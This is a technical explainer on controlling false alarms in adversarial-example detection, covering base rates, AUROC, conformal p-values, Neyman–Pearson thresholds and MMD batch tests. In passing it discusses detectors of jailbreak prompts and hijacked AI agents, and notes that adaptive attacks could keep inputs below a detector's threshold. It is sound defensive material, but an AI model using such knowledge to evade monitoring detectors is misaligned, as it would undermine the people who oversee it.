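# Controlling false alarms when detecting adversarial examples: tests on batches and detectors for single inputs

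## What counts as a false alarm, and why its rate matters

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual case is a photograph with pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but cause an image classifier to put it in the wrong class. One defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, a program that checks inputs for signs of manipulation and raises an alarm when it finds them. Every practical detector also raises alarms on some clean inputs, which are inputs that nobody has manipulated. These are false alarms, and how often they occur largely determines whether the detector is usable.

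*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that cut the accuracy of an undefended classifier, ResNet-110, from 92.49% on clean test images to 0%. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image in small steps. At each step it computes which way each pixel value should move to increase the classifier's error, moves it a little, and pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original. In this test, no value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

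### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A detector usually starts by giving each input a score, which is higher the more suspicious the input looks. Yun and colleagues combine two measurements. The first is how badly small auxiliary networks, trained only on clean images, reconstruct the classifier's intermediate layers from its last layer. The second is how much the classifier's output changes when the image is mildly transformed. The operator then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it.

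Three quantities describe the result:

- The false-alarm rate is the probability that the detector flags a clean input. Other names for it are the false-positive rate and the Type I error rate.
- Power, or the true-positive rate, is the probability that the detector flags an attack.
- The significance level, written α, is the largest false-alarm rate the operator agrees to accept.

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on the detector and its traffic, and can differ a good deal from the chosen significance level. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) set the thresholds of eight image detectors to limit the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, using the scores of clean images held back for the purpose (a calibration set). On 100,000 other clean images, their own detector raised 27 false alarms, a rate of 0.027%, and its strongest competitor raised 89.

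Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose that clean scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that adversarial scores follow the same curve centred on 2, so the two overlap heavily. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 64%, meaning that the detector flags 64% of adversarial inputs. Raising the threshold to 2.33 lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and power to 37%. At 3.09, they fall to 0.1% and 14%. Only a better score, with less overlap between the curves, could improve both the false-alarm rate and power at once.

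Real scores behave the same way. Against a simple one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, Yun and colleagues' detector catches 57.67% of adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 99.34% at a rate of 25%. Over the same range, the share of clean images that the system both classifies correctly and lets through falls from 91.77% to 71.66%.

Flagging a clean image is a false alarm even if the classifier mislabels the image and the operator would have found the warning useful. Many evaluations exclude failed attacks when calculating power. Wan and Yang count only attacks that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, which left 3,066 of the original 5,000 images in their main test.

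### One input or a whole batch

The errors discussed so far are those of per-input detectors, which decide on each input separately. A batch test gives one verdict on a whole group. It compares a query batch of m incoming inputs with a reference set of n trusted clean ones, and checks whether the two groups could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a Type I error as declaring a clean batch adversarial, and power as the probability of flagging a batch with attacks in it. A common version of the test measures the distance between the groups by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between two samples. The threshold comes from a permutation test, which reshuffles the pooled inputs many times to see how large a distance arises by chance. In *USAD*'s experiments, the MMD test had a power of 59%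 on batches of 20 adversarial examples, 78% on batches of 50 and 91% on batches of 100.

An alarm from a batch test is ambiguous because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the test detects a difference between distributions, and an attack is only one possible cause. If the reference set holds daytime photographs and the batch holds innocent ones taken at night, the test correctly rejects equality, but the operator gets an alarm with no attack behind it. For the operator this is a false alarm, and the term is used here in that sense, to mean an alarm on a unit that contains no attack.

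A rate of 5% means quite different things for the two units. Take a clean group of 50 inputs. A batch test at 5% flags the group with probability at most 5%. A per-input detector at 5% gets 50 chances to go wrong, and if the inputs are independent, the probability that it raises at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The probability of at least one false alarm is 40% for a group of 10 and over 99% for a group of 100. To hold that probability at 5% for 50 clean inputs, the per-input rate a must satisfy 1 − (1 − a)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives a ≈ 0.1%. Dividing 5% by 50 gives nearly the same answer and does not require the alarms to be independent, because the probability of at least one alarm can never exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Dependence usually lowers the 92% figure for 50 inputs. Fifty near-identical frames from one camera would tend to either all trigger the detector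 or all pass, and in the extreme case the group's probability falls back to 5%.

The per-input detector is working as specified when it raises an average of 2.5 false alarms per 50 clean inputs. Its 5% rate applies to each input and doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the group to 5%. A batch test's 5% rate applies to each batch, and is just as easy to misread as a rate per input. Over 1,000 clean inputs in 20 batches, the batch test raises one false alarm on average and the per-input detector raises 50, but the batch test's one alarm casts suspicion on 50 clean inputs.

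### The base-rate problem

Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are adversarial. A per-input detector with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 clean inputs. Even if it catches all ten attacks, only about one in six of its alarms is real.

The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. Write π for the prevalence of attacks (their share of all units), P for power and F for the false-alarm rate. Of all units, a fraction πP are attacks that raise an alarm and a fraction (1 − π)F are clean units that raise one, so

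precision = πP / (πP + (1 − π)F).

With the measured rates of Yun and colleagues for the one-step attack, and ten attacks among 1,000 inputs, the formula gives the following.

| False-alarm rate per input | Power | False alarms | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 9.9 | 5.8 | 37% |
| 5% | 86.79% | 49.5 | 8.7 | 15% |
| 10% | 95.42% | 99.0 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 25% | 99.34% | 247.5 | 9.9 | 4% |

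By the formula, at least half of all alarms are real only if F is at most πP / (1 − π), which for rare attacks is roughly the prevalence times the power. If one input in a hundred is an attack, a false-alarm rate much above 1% makes most alarms false, however high the power. If one in ten thousand is an attack, the limit is around 0.01%. Wan and Yang measured a false-alarm rate of 0.027% and a power of 99.97% against a PGD attack that ignored the detector. With these rates, precision is 97% if one input in a hundred is an attack and 27% if one in ten thousand is.

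The argument entered computer security through intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in the logs of computer systems. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduced it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy is to ignore the base rate, here one in 10,000, when interpreting a positive result.

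The security example assumed a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 come from intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to about 58%, but keeping detection perfect and raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson acknowledged that the prevalence was an assumption, but the conclusion holds across a fair range of values. When attacks are this rare, false alarms limit a detector's usefulness far more than misses do.

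False alarms also erode operators' trust. The journal version of Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggest that most have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. The article calls this a "50% false alarm rate", a loose usage that still causes confusion, because the figure is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus precision. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5%, measured over harmless inputs, can easily have 85% of its alarms false. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem persisted, with most machine-learning intrusion detectors raising around one false alarm per hundred harmless events.

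Published precision figures are often higher than a detector would achieve in real use, because test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic does. A detector that catches every attack and has a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of 95% on a test set that is half attacks, but only 17% on traffic that is 1% attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations in a neighbouring field, the detection of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

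The formula also holds for batches, with π as the share of batches that contain an attack. This share depends on how the attacks are spread across batches. If ten attacks are scattered at random over 20 batches of 50 inputs, about eight batches will contain at least one. Attacked batches are then common but hard to tell from clean ones, because each usually holds only one or two adversarial inputs. If all ten attacks arrive in the same batch, only one batch in 20 contains an attack, but its contamination fraction, the share of the batch that is adversarial, is 20%.

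### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Many papers on detectors lead with the AUROC, which does not depend on choosing a single threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots power against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, equivalently defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

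The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but an operator cares only about the lowest rates. The part of the curve below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total. A detector that caught nothing until its false-alarm rate reached 1%, and everything from there on, would have an AUROC of 0.99. Carlini, Chien and colleagues made the same argument in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) about attacks that guess whether a record was in a model's training data. More than half of the area under their example curve came from false-positive rates above 50%, where the attack was useless. They recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

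The bell curves from earlier show how much the AUROC can hide. In this example, the clean scores stay as they were, and the adversarial scores have three different spreads, each centred so that the AUROC is exactly 0.92.

| Adversarial scores | Power at 5% | Power at 1% | Power at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1.58, standard deviation 0.5 | 45% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Centre 2, standard deviation 1 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
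| Centre 3.16, standard deviation 2 | 78% | 66% | 51% |

Under a strict limit on false alarms, a detector catches only the attacks that score above nearly all clean inputs. The average separation between attacks and clean inputs is a weak guide to how many do. Wan and Yang make the same point about images. With all eight of their detectors set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the share of successful PGD attacks caught ranged from 13.8% to 99.97%.

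AUROC also does not account for prevalence. One of the agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

A detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss most attacks when its threshold is set for few false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into answering requests it would normally refuse. One detector had a mean AUROC of 0.962 over twelve families of attack. It caught 74.2% of attacks on average with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, but only 17.4% with the threshold set for 1%. On another language model, the same detector's catch rate for one family jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

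## Setting a false-alarm limit for single inputs

To use a score as a detector, an operator has to choose an operating point, which is a threshold with its resulting false-alarm rate and power. Batch tests have a built-in significance level, and people often claim that only batch tests can control false alarms. Early papers on per-input detectors help explain this claim, because they usually proposed a score, showed that it ranked attacks above clean inputs, and left the threshold to the user.

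### Early detectors and the missing threshold

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes a small network that reads a classifier's intermediate layers and labels each image clean or adversarial. The network was trained on 45,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and an adversarial copy of each. The test set was also half adversarial, and the measure was accuracy, which exceeded 90% for the most damaging attacks. With that split, 90% accuracy is compatible with any false-alarm rate from 0 to 20%.

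A year later, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a score based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an input. This growth is faster just outside the region that clean data occupy, where adversarial examples tend to lie. The team estimated the growth rate at every layer of the classifier and fed the estimates to a logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images. Against the strongest attack they tried, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 98.94%. The regression's natural cut-off, a predicted probability of 50%, depends on the mix of training examples and implies no particular false-alarm rate.

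*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) scores an image by the Mahalanobis distance between its features inside the network and the nearest class average. This distance accounts for the spread and correlation of the features. The introduction reports that the detector catches 95.8% of attacks of one kind when it accepts 95% of clean images (a 5% false-alarm rate), compared with 82.9% for local intrinsic dimensionality. But the results table gives almost the same figures, 95.84% and 82.23%, as AUROC. One of the labels is probably wrong, so it is unclear how many attacks the detector caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

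Some later work sets the rate of missed attacks in advance instead of the false-alarm rate. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) reports the false-alarm rate at which a detector catches 95% of attacks. That rate ranged from about 1% to over 80%, depending on the attack. An operator who set the threshold this way would learn the false-alarm rate only afterward. AUROC has also remained the usual metric. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) uses it to compare a new method with EPS-AD, a detector based on the expected perturbation score, which averages a diffusion model's response to an image over several levels of added noise.

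*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package, states that anomaly detectors in general have the same problem, because the false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold is typically unclear until the system is running. An operator can address this by adding a separate calibration step to any of these scores.

### The procedure

1. **Freeze the score.** The network's weights, the preprocessing and the choice between candidate detectors all stop changing.
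2. **Hold back clean inputs.** These form the calibration set. They must have played no part in building the score, and they should come from the traffic that the detector will face.
3. **Set the threshold** from the calibration scores, using one of the rules below.
4. **Check the result** on further clean inputs that played no part in steps 1 to 3.

The order of the steps matters because a detector has usually learned to give its own training images low scores, so a threshold based on them will be too low for new images and will raise too many false alarms. Changing the score after step 3 has a similar effect, because the threshold was set for the old score.

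Suitable clean inputs can be hard to find. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of email screening, points out that confirmed-legitimate messages are not a random sample of legitimate mail. A message may be confirmed because an automatic filter cleared it, an analyst reviewed it or a customer vouched for it. A calibration set containing only messages that passed an earlier filter would lack the odd-looking legitimate ones, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

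Step 4 often needs more inputs than people expect. If a detector raises no alarms on N clean inputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Wan and Yang saw no false alarms on 2,000 clean photographs of food. This supports the 0.5% limit they had set for that test, but it would not support a 0.1% limit, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%. If an operator moves the threshold because a check failed, the next check needs fresh inputs.

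### From a quantile to a conformal p-value

The obvious rule for step 3 is to set the threshold at the empirical quantile, so that a share α of the calibration scores lies above it. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α on the calibration set but gives no exact guarantee for new inputs. With 20 calibration inputs and α = 5%, one score may lie above the threshold, so the threshold is the second-highest score. A new clean score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, and two of them are above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is therefore 2/21 on average, or 9.5%. The excess shrinks as the calibration set grows, and with 1,000 inputs the average is 5.1%.

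The conformal p-value removes the excess by counting the new input as well. For a new input with score s and a calibration set of size n,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags the input if p ≤ α. With 20 calibration inputs, it flags only a score above all 20, which happens to a clean input with probability 1/21, or 4.8%.

The proof that this works assumes that the new clean input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

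- Suppose first that no two scores are equal. Let R be the new score's rank from the top among all n + 1 scores, so that p = R / (n + 1).
- By exchangeability, R is equally likely to be 1, 2, …, n + 1.
- The detector flags the input if R ≤ α(n + 1). The probability of that is the whole-number part of α(n + 1), divided by n + 1, which is at most α.
- If scores tie, break the ties at random to get a rank R′ that is again uniform. Counting every tied calibration score as "at least as high" makes R at least as large as R′. The detector then flags the input no more often than before.

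The proof does not depend on how the score works, so a poor score keeps the false-alarm guarantee but catches few attacks. The p-value measures how unusual the score is among clean inputs, not the probability that the input is clean or adversarial. Calculating that probability also requires the base rate of attacks.

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with too few of them can never raise an alarm under a strict limit. It needs at least 99 calibration inputs at α = 1% and at least 999 at α = 0.1%.

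### The guarantee is an average over calibration sets

The probability in the proof is taken over random draws of both the new input and the calibration set. But an operator draws one calibration set and then uses it for months. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the conformal guarantee holds on average over many users with different calibration sets, so some users will draw an unlucky set and get too many false alarms for as long as they use it.

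The realised false-alarm rate varies from one calibration set to another. If the scores are continuous and the inputs independent, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is the whole-number part of α(n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat the scores as uniform random numbers, whose ordered values have Beta distributions. When α(n + 1) is a whole number, the mean is α and the standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

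| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation of the realised rate | Share of calibration sets with a rate above 5% | Rate exceeded by one set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | 44% | 9.0% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 48% | 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 49% | 5.4% |

A larger calibration set reduces how far the false-alarm rate tends to overshoot the limit, but close to half of all sets still produce a rate above it. Stricter limits need more data for the same relative accuracy, because with n calibration inputs the standard deviation of the rate is roughly 1/√(nα) times the limit α. At α = 0.1% with 999 calibration inputs, the standard deviation is as large as the limit, and one set in 20 gives a rate of about 0.3% or more.

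The shared calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs dependent. If the set has unusually low scores, all the p-values are too small. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values into one verdict on a group, adds up their logarithms and assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that, for large samples and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the method's actual rate rises to 20.5% when the group is three times the size of the calibration set. For one calibration set in ten, it is above 71.7%. They derive a corrected cut-off. They also prove that a common procedure for limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are clean, remains valid despite the dependence.

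### The Neyman–Pearson rule

An operator with one calibration set may instead want a guarantee that the true false-alarm rate of this particular detector is at most α, except with a small probability δ. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) formalized such guarantees for conformal methods. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned the idea into a rule for any classifier that produces a score.

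They first showed how the plain quantile fails, using a simulation with the same two bell curves as the example in the previous section. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points and, for each one, chose a threshold that at most 5% of its clean points exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%. Estimating the rate by cross-validation, which averages over several subsets of the data, did no better.

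Their rule sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest, takes the k-th as the threshold, and flags any input that scores above it. To choose k, let q be the score that a clean input exceeds with probability exactly α. The detector's true rate is above α only if the threshold lies below q, and for that at least k of the n calibration scores must lie below q. Each does so independently with probability 1 − α, so

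P(true rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed over j = k, …, n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The rule takes the smallest k that makes this sum at most δ. With tied scores, the sum is an upper bound on the probability, and the guarantee still holds.

The smallest workable calibration set follows from the extreme case k = n, where the threshold is the highest calibration score. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^n, and the requirement (1 − α)^n ≤ δ gives

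n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With fewer calibration inputs than the minimum, even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold to guarantee the false-alarm limit. For δ = 5%, this minimum is about three times the number needed for a conformal p-value to be low enough to raise any alarm.

| Limit α | Smallest set for a conformal alarm | Smallest set for the Neyman–Pearson rule, δ = 5% | Average false-alarm rate under that rule at its smallest set |
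|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 0.033% |

As the last column shows, a detector calibrated on the minimum number of inputs raises false alarms at about a third of the permitted rate, which reduces its power. More calibration data recover most of the lost power. At α = δ = 5%, the average false-alarm rate is 2.0% with 99 calibration inputs, 3.9% with 999 and 4.6% with 9,999. On the bell curves, a rate of 2.0% corresponds to a power of 48% and a rate of 3.9% to 59%, compared with 64% at the full 5%.

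Conformal p-values can give the same guarantee if the operator compares them with a stricter cut-off than α. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) uses the Beta distribution to find the loosest cut-off that keeps the realised false-alarm rate below α with probability 1 − δ. With 999 calibration inputs and α = δ = 5%, the detector flags inputs with p ≤ 3.9% instead of p ≤ 5%. For continuous scores, this cut-off is equivalent to the Neyman–Pearson threshold.

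Both versions cover one limit, chosen in advance. An operator who wants several alarm levels, or expects to change the limit later, needs a guarantee that holds for all thresholds at once. Bates and colleagues provide this by raising every p-value by an amount that depends on n and δ. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046.

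All these stronger guarantees require clean inputs to be drawn independently from a single distribution, which assumes slightly more than exchangeability. None of them holds without some correction if that distribution changes.

### VoteAlign: a limit of one in a thousand

The best evidence that the Neyman–Pearson rule works for adversarial examples comes from Wan and Yang's VoteAlign, published in November 2026. It protects an image classifier based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. VoteAlign has three small scoring models that use CLIP's internal features. Two use features from three layers, and one uses only the last layer. Wan and Yang trained them on 8,000 pairs, each containing a clean image and a PGD attack on it. For two of the three models, the training objective also penalised the highest-scoring 1% of clean images when they scored close to or above attacks. These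 images determine the threshold when the false-alarm limit is strict.

VoteAlign brings the three scores to a common scale, averages them and compares the average with the threshold. A separate linear classifier, trained on the same features, then checks each alarm and can cancel it. Because this check only removes alarms, a false-alarm guarantee for the average also holds for the complete detector. In ten retrainings, the check removed 61.9% of the false alarms from the average alone, while the mean number of missed attacks rose from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

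The nominal target was α = 0.1% with δ = 5%, and the calibration set held 50,000 clean images. The rule therefore leaves 38 calibration images above the threshold, which implies an average false-alarm rate of about 0.078%. Wan and Yang used this rule for all eight detectors in the comparison described earlier, and every detector stayed within the limit, with measured rates from 0.027% to 0.099%. VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms, and its strongest competitor, which scores an image by the effect of padding it, raised 89. VoteAlign caught 99.97% of the successful PGD attacks and missed one, while the competitor caught 95.56% and missed 136.

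These results count against the claim that only batch tests can control false alarms. One of the seven other detectors is derived from the local intrinsic dimensionality detector, which had no calibrated threshold. Once calibrated, the derived detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.096%, in line with the target, but at that strict limit it caught only 22.31% of the PGD attacks.

The effect of calibration-set size also matched the theory. Wan and Yang kept VoteAlign's models fixed and drew calibration sets of different sizes. Sets of 3,000, just above the minimum of 2,995, gave false-alarm rates between 0.007% and 0.036%. With sets of 20,000, the range narrowed to between 0.024% and 0.031%, and the mean rose from 0.0206% to 0.0261%. This rise is expected because the rule is most conservative when data are scarce.

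Precision depends on whether an operator relies on the measured rate or only on the guaranteed one.

| Detector and false-alarm rate | Precision if 0.1% of inputs are attacks | Precision if 1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign, measured 0.027% | 79% | 97% |
| VoteAlign, at the 0.1% limit | 50% | 91% |
| Padding method, measured 0.089% | 52% | 92% |

The measured false-alarm rate for VoteAlign is fairly certain, with a 95% upper bound of 0.0372%. The rate applies only to clean images like those in the test, which came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

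The detection figures deserve more caution. The attacks had full access to the classifier but were designed only to make it misclassify, not to evade the detector. An adaptive attack would also be designed to keep VoteAlign's score below the threshold. This could greatly reduce the 99.97% detection figure, though it wouldn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, which concerns only clean inputs. Wan and Yang also acknowledge that earlier reports used the same evaluation images, so some design choices may have been fitted to them.

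### Coarse scores and ties

VoteAlign's scores are continuous, so its threshold can be set almost anywhere. Some detectors produce only a few distinct scores, so no threshold can achieve most false-alarm rates. Bista and colleagues studied this in October 2026 with phishing and spam detectors, which also need to limit false alarms. They compared BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task, with two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked to state the probability that an email was phishing. Over the whole collection, BERT gave 1,176 different scores, Claude gave 11, and GPT-4o gave 10.

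Bista and colleagues set two thresholds with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, one on ordinary validation data and the other with conformal p-values from 2,000 legitimate emails. They tested both on 3,911 other legitimate emails and 4,080 malicious or unwanted ones.

| Scoring model | Validation threshold: false-alarm rate | Validation threshold: power | Conformal: false-alarm rate | Conformal: power |
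|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal rule met the target every time, but Bista and colleagues call the result for GPT-4o undeployable. When many clean emails share a score, a threshold has to flag all of them or none. The conformal count gives a tied email the worst rank in its group, so it flags the group only if the whole group fits under the limit. For GPT-4o, flagging the next group down would have pushed the false-alarm rate past 1%, so the detector had to stop at 0.1%. Relaxing the limit may therefore change nothing, as with Claude, whose results were identical at limits of 1% and 5%. Two standard ways to recalibrate probabilities, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, gave the same results as the validation threshold for both general-purpose models,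 because they change the scores without separating emails that share one.

A score with more distinct values helps. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three answers per email. Compared with a single random answer, this raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the power from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%. The averaging and the prompt wording are both part of how the score is computed, so both have to be fixed before calibration.

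Another option is to break ties at random, flagging some emails in a tied group and passing the rest. This uses the full permitted false-alarm rate, and it raised GPT-4o's power to 80.0% in the fixed-answer version. But 17.2% of its verdicts then depended on the random draw, so an analyst who ran the same email twice could get two different answers.

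## Running a batch test

Like a calibrated per-input detector, a batch test compares a score for how suspicious the data looks with a threshold derived from clean data. The batch test's score describes a whole group of inputs, and its threshold comes from a permutation test.

### From two groups to one verdict

1. Collect a reference set of n trusted clean inputs from the kind of traffic that the system will face.
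2. Collect a query batch of m incoming inputs. Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping recent queries in a queue and running the test whenever enough have arrived, or continuously on a sliding window.
3. State the null hypothesis, which is that the reference inputs and the queries come from the same distribution. A clean batch satisfies it unless clean traffic has changed.
4. Compute a test statistic, a single number that should be larger the more the two groups differ.
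5. Find a threshold that the statistic exceeds with probability at most α if the null hypothesis is true.
6. Flag the batch if the statistic exceeds the threshold.

A batch that passes the test may still contain adversarial examples. The batch may be too small for the test to detect them, or the attack may alter something that the statistic does not measure.

Setting the threshold is the hard part, because nobody knows in advance how far apart two clean groups of images tend to be on a given statistic. A permutation test estimates this from the data. Suppose a per-input detector gives four reference inputs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and three queries the scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the statistic is the absolute difference between the two group averages, its value is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55.

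If all seven inputs are clean and come from one distribution, chance alone determines which three are the queries. The 35 ways to choose three inputs out of seven are then equally likely, and the observed choice gives the largest gap. (The next largest gap, 0.50, comes from putting the three lowest scores in the query group.) The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, is therefore 1/35, or about 0.029. This is below α = 5%, so the test flags the batch.

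With so few inputs, the p-value can only move in steps of 1/35. A division ranked second would have a p-value of 2/35, or 5.7%, and would not raise an alarm at α = 5%. The true false-alarm rate at that level is therefore 2.9%, and at α = 1% the test could never raise an alarm. Larger groups remove this problem but have too many possible divisions to try them all. With two groups of 50, there are about 10²⁹, so in practice a program tries a random sample.

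### Why the limit holds for any statistic

Let T₀ be the observed statistic and let T₁, …, T_R be its values after R random reshuffles of the pooled inputs. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of reshuffles with a statistic at least as large as T₀) / (R + 1),

and the test flags the batch if p ≤ α. The proof that a clean batch triggers an alarm with probability at most α assumes that the n + m pooled inputs are exchangeable.

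- Look at the pool without its labels, so that the inputs are known but not which of them were queries. By exchangeability, every way of dealing them into a reference group of n and a query group of m is equally likely to be the one that really occurred.
- Each reshuffle deals the same inputs again at random. Given the pool, T₀, T₁, …, T_R are therefore R + 1 independent draws from the same distribution.
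- The rest follows as for conformal p-values. Without ties, T₀ is equally likely to take any of the R + 1 ranks, so p ≤ α has a probability of at most α. Ties only make an alarm less likely.

When the query batch contains only one input, the batch test's p-value is a conformal p-value. The statistic is then the query's own score, and the pool can be divided in n + 1 ways, one for each input that could have been the query. The share of divisions with a score at least as high as the query's is exactly the conformal formula. A batch test's guarantee therefore comes from the same argument as the guarantee for single inputs, applied to a whole batch, and is no stronger.

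As with conformal p-values, calibration keeps the test valid even with a bad statistic, but the test's power depends on the statistic. In the example with seven scores, replacing the gap between the two groups' averages with the gap between their variances raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.94, and the test misses an obvious difference. The reference scores and the queries are about equally spread out, so 33 of the 35 divisions give a variance gap at least as large as the observed one. Even a statistic that ignores the inputs and returns a random number gives a valid test, but at α = 5% it flags about 5% of attacked batches as well as about 5% of clean ones.

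The guarantee holds only if the test computes the statistic in the same way for the real division and the reshuffled ones. A statistic tuned to separate this reference set from this query batch will score the real division too highly, unless the program repeats the tuning for every reshuffle or does it on separate data.

Exchangeability can also fail when every input is clean. Suppose the reference set mixes frames from many street cameras, and each query batch holds 50 consecutive frames from one camera. Over a long period, the queries have the same distribution as the reference set. But the frames within a batch resemble each other far more than a random sample would, so a sensitive statistic will flag nearly every batch.

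α is an average over both random reference sets and random batches, so an unusual reference set can keep the false alarm rate above α for as long as it is used, just as an unlucky calibration set can.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Most batch tests for adversarial examples use MMD or a variant of it. The estimate from a reference set x₁, …, xₙ and a query batch y₁, …, yₘ is

MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (nm).

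The first two sums run over all ordered pairs of different inputs within a group, and the last runs over all pairs with one input from each group. The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. The first term is the average similarity among reference inputs, the second is the average similarity among queries, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the groups come from the same distribution, a query resembles a reference input about as much as it resembles another query, so the terms cancel except for noise, which can make the estimate slightly negative.

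A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / w²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger width w makes it fall more slowly. With w = 0.5, the average similarity is 0.881 among the reference scores, 0.925 among the queries and 0.327 between the groups, so MMD² is 0.881 + 0.925 − 2 × 0.327 = 1.15. No other division of the seven scores gives a value that high, so the p-value is again 1/35.

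The name comes from an equivalent definition. MMD is the largest gap between a function's average over one distribution and its average over the other, among all functions in a class determined by the kernel. One can also picture the kernel as placing every input at a point in a space with very many dimensions, where MMD is the distance between the centres of the two groups.

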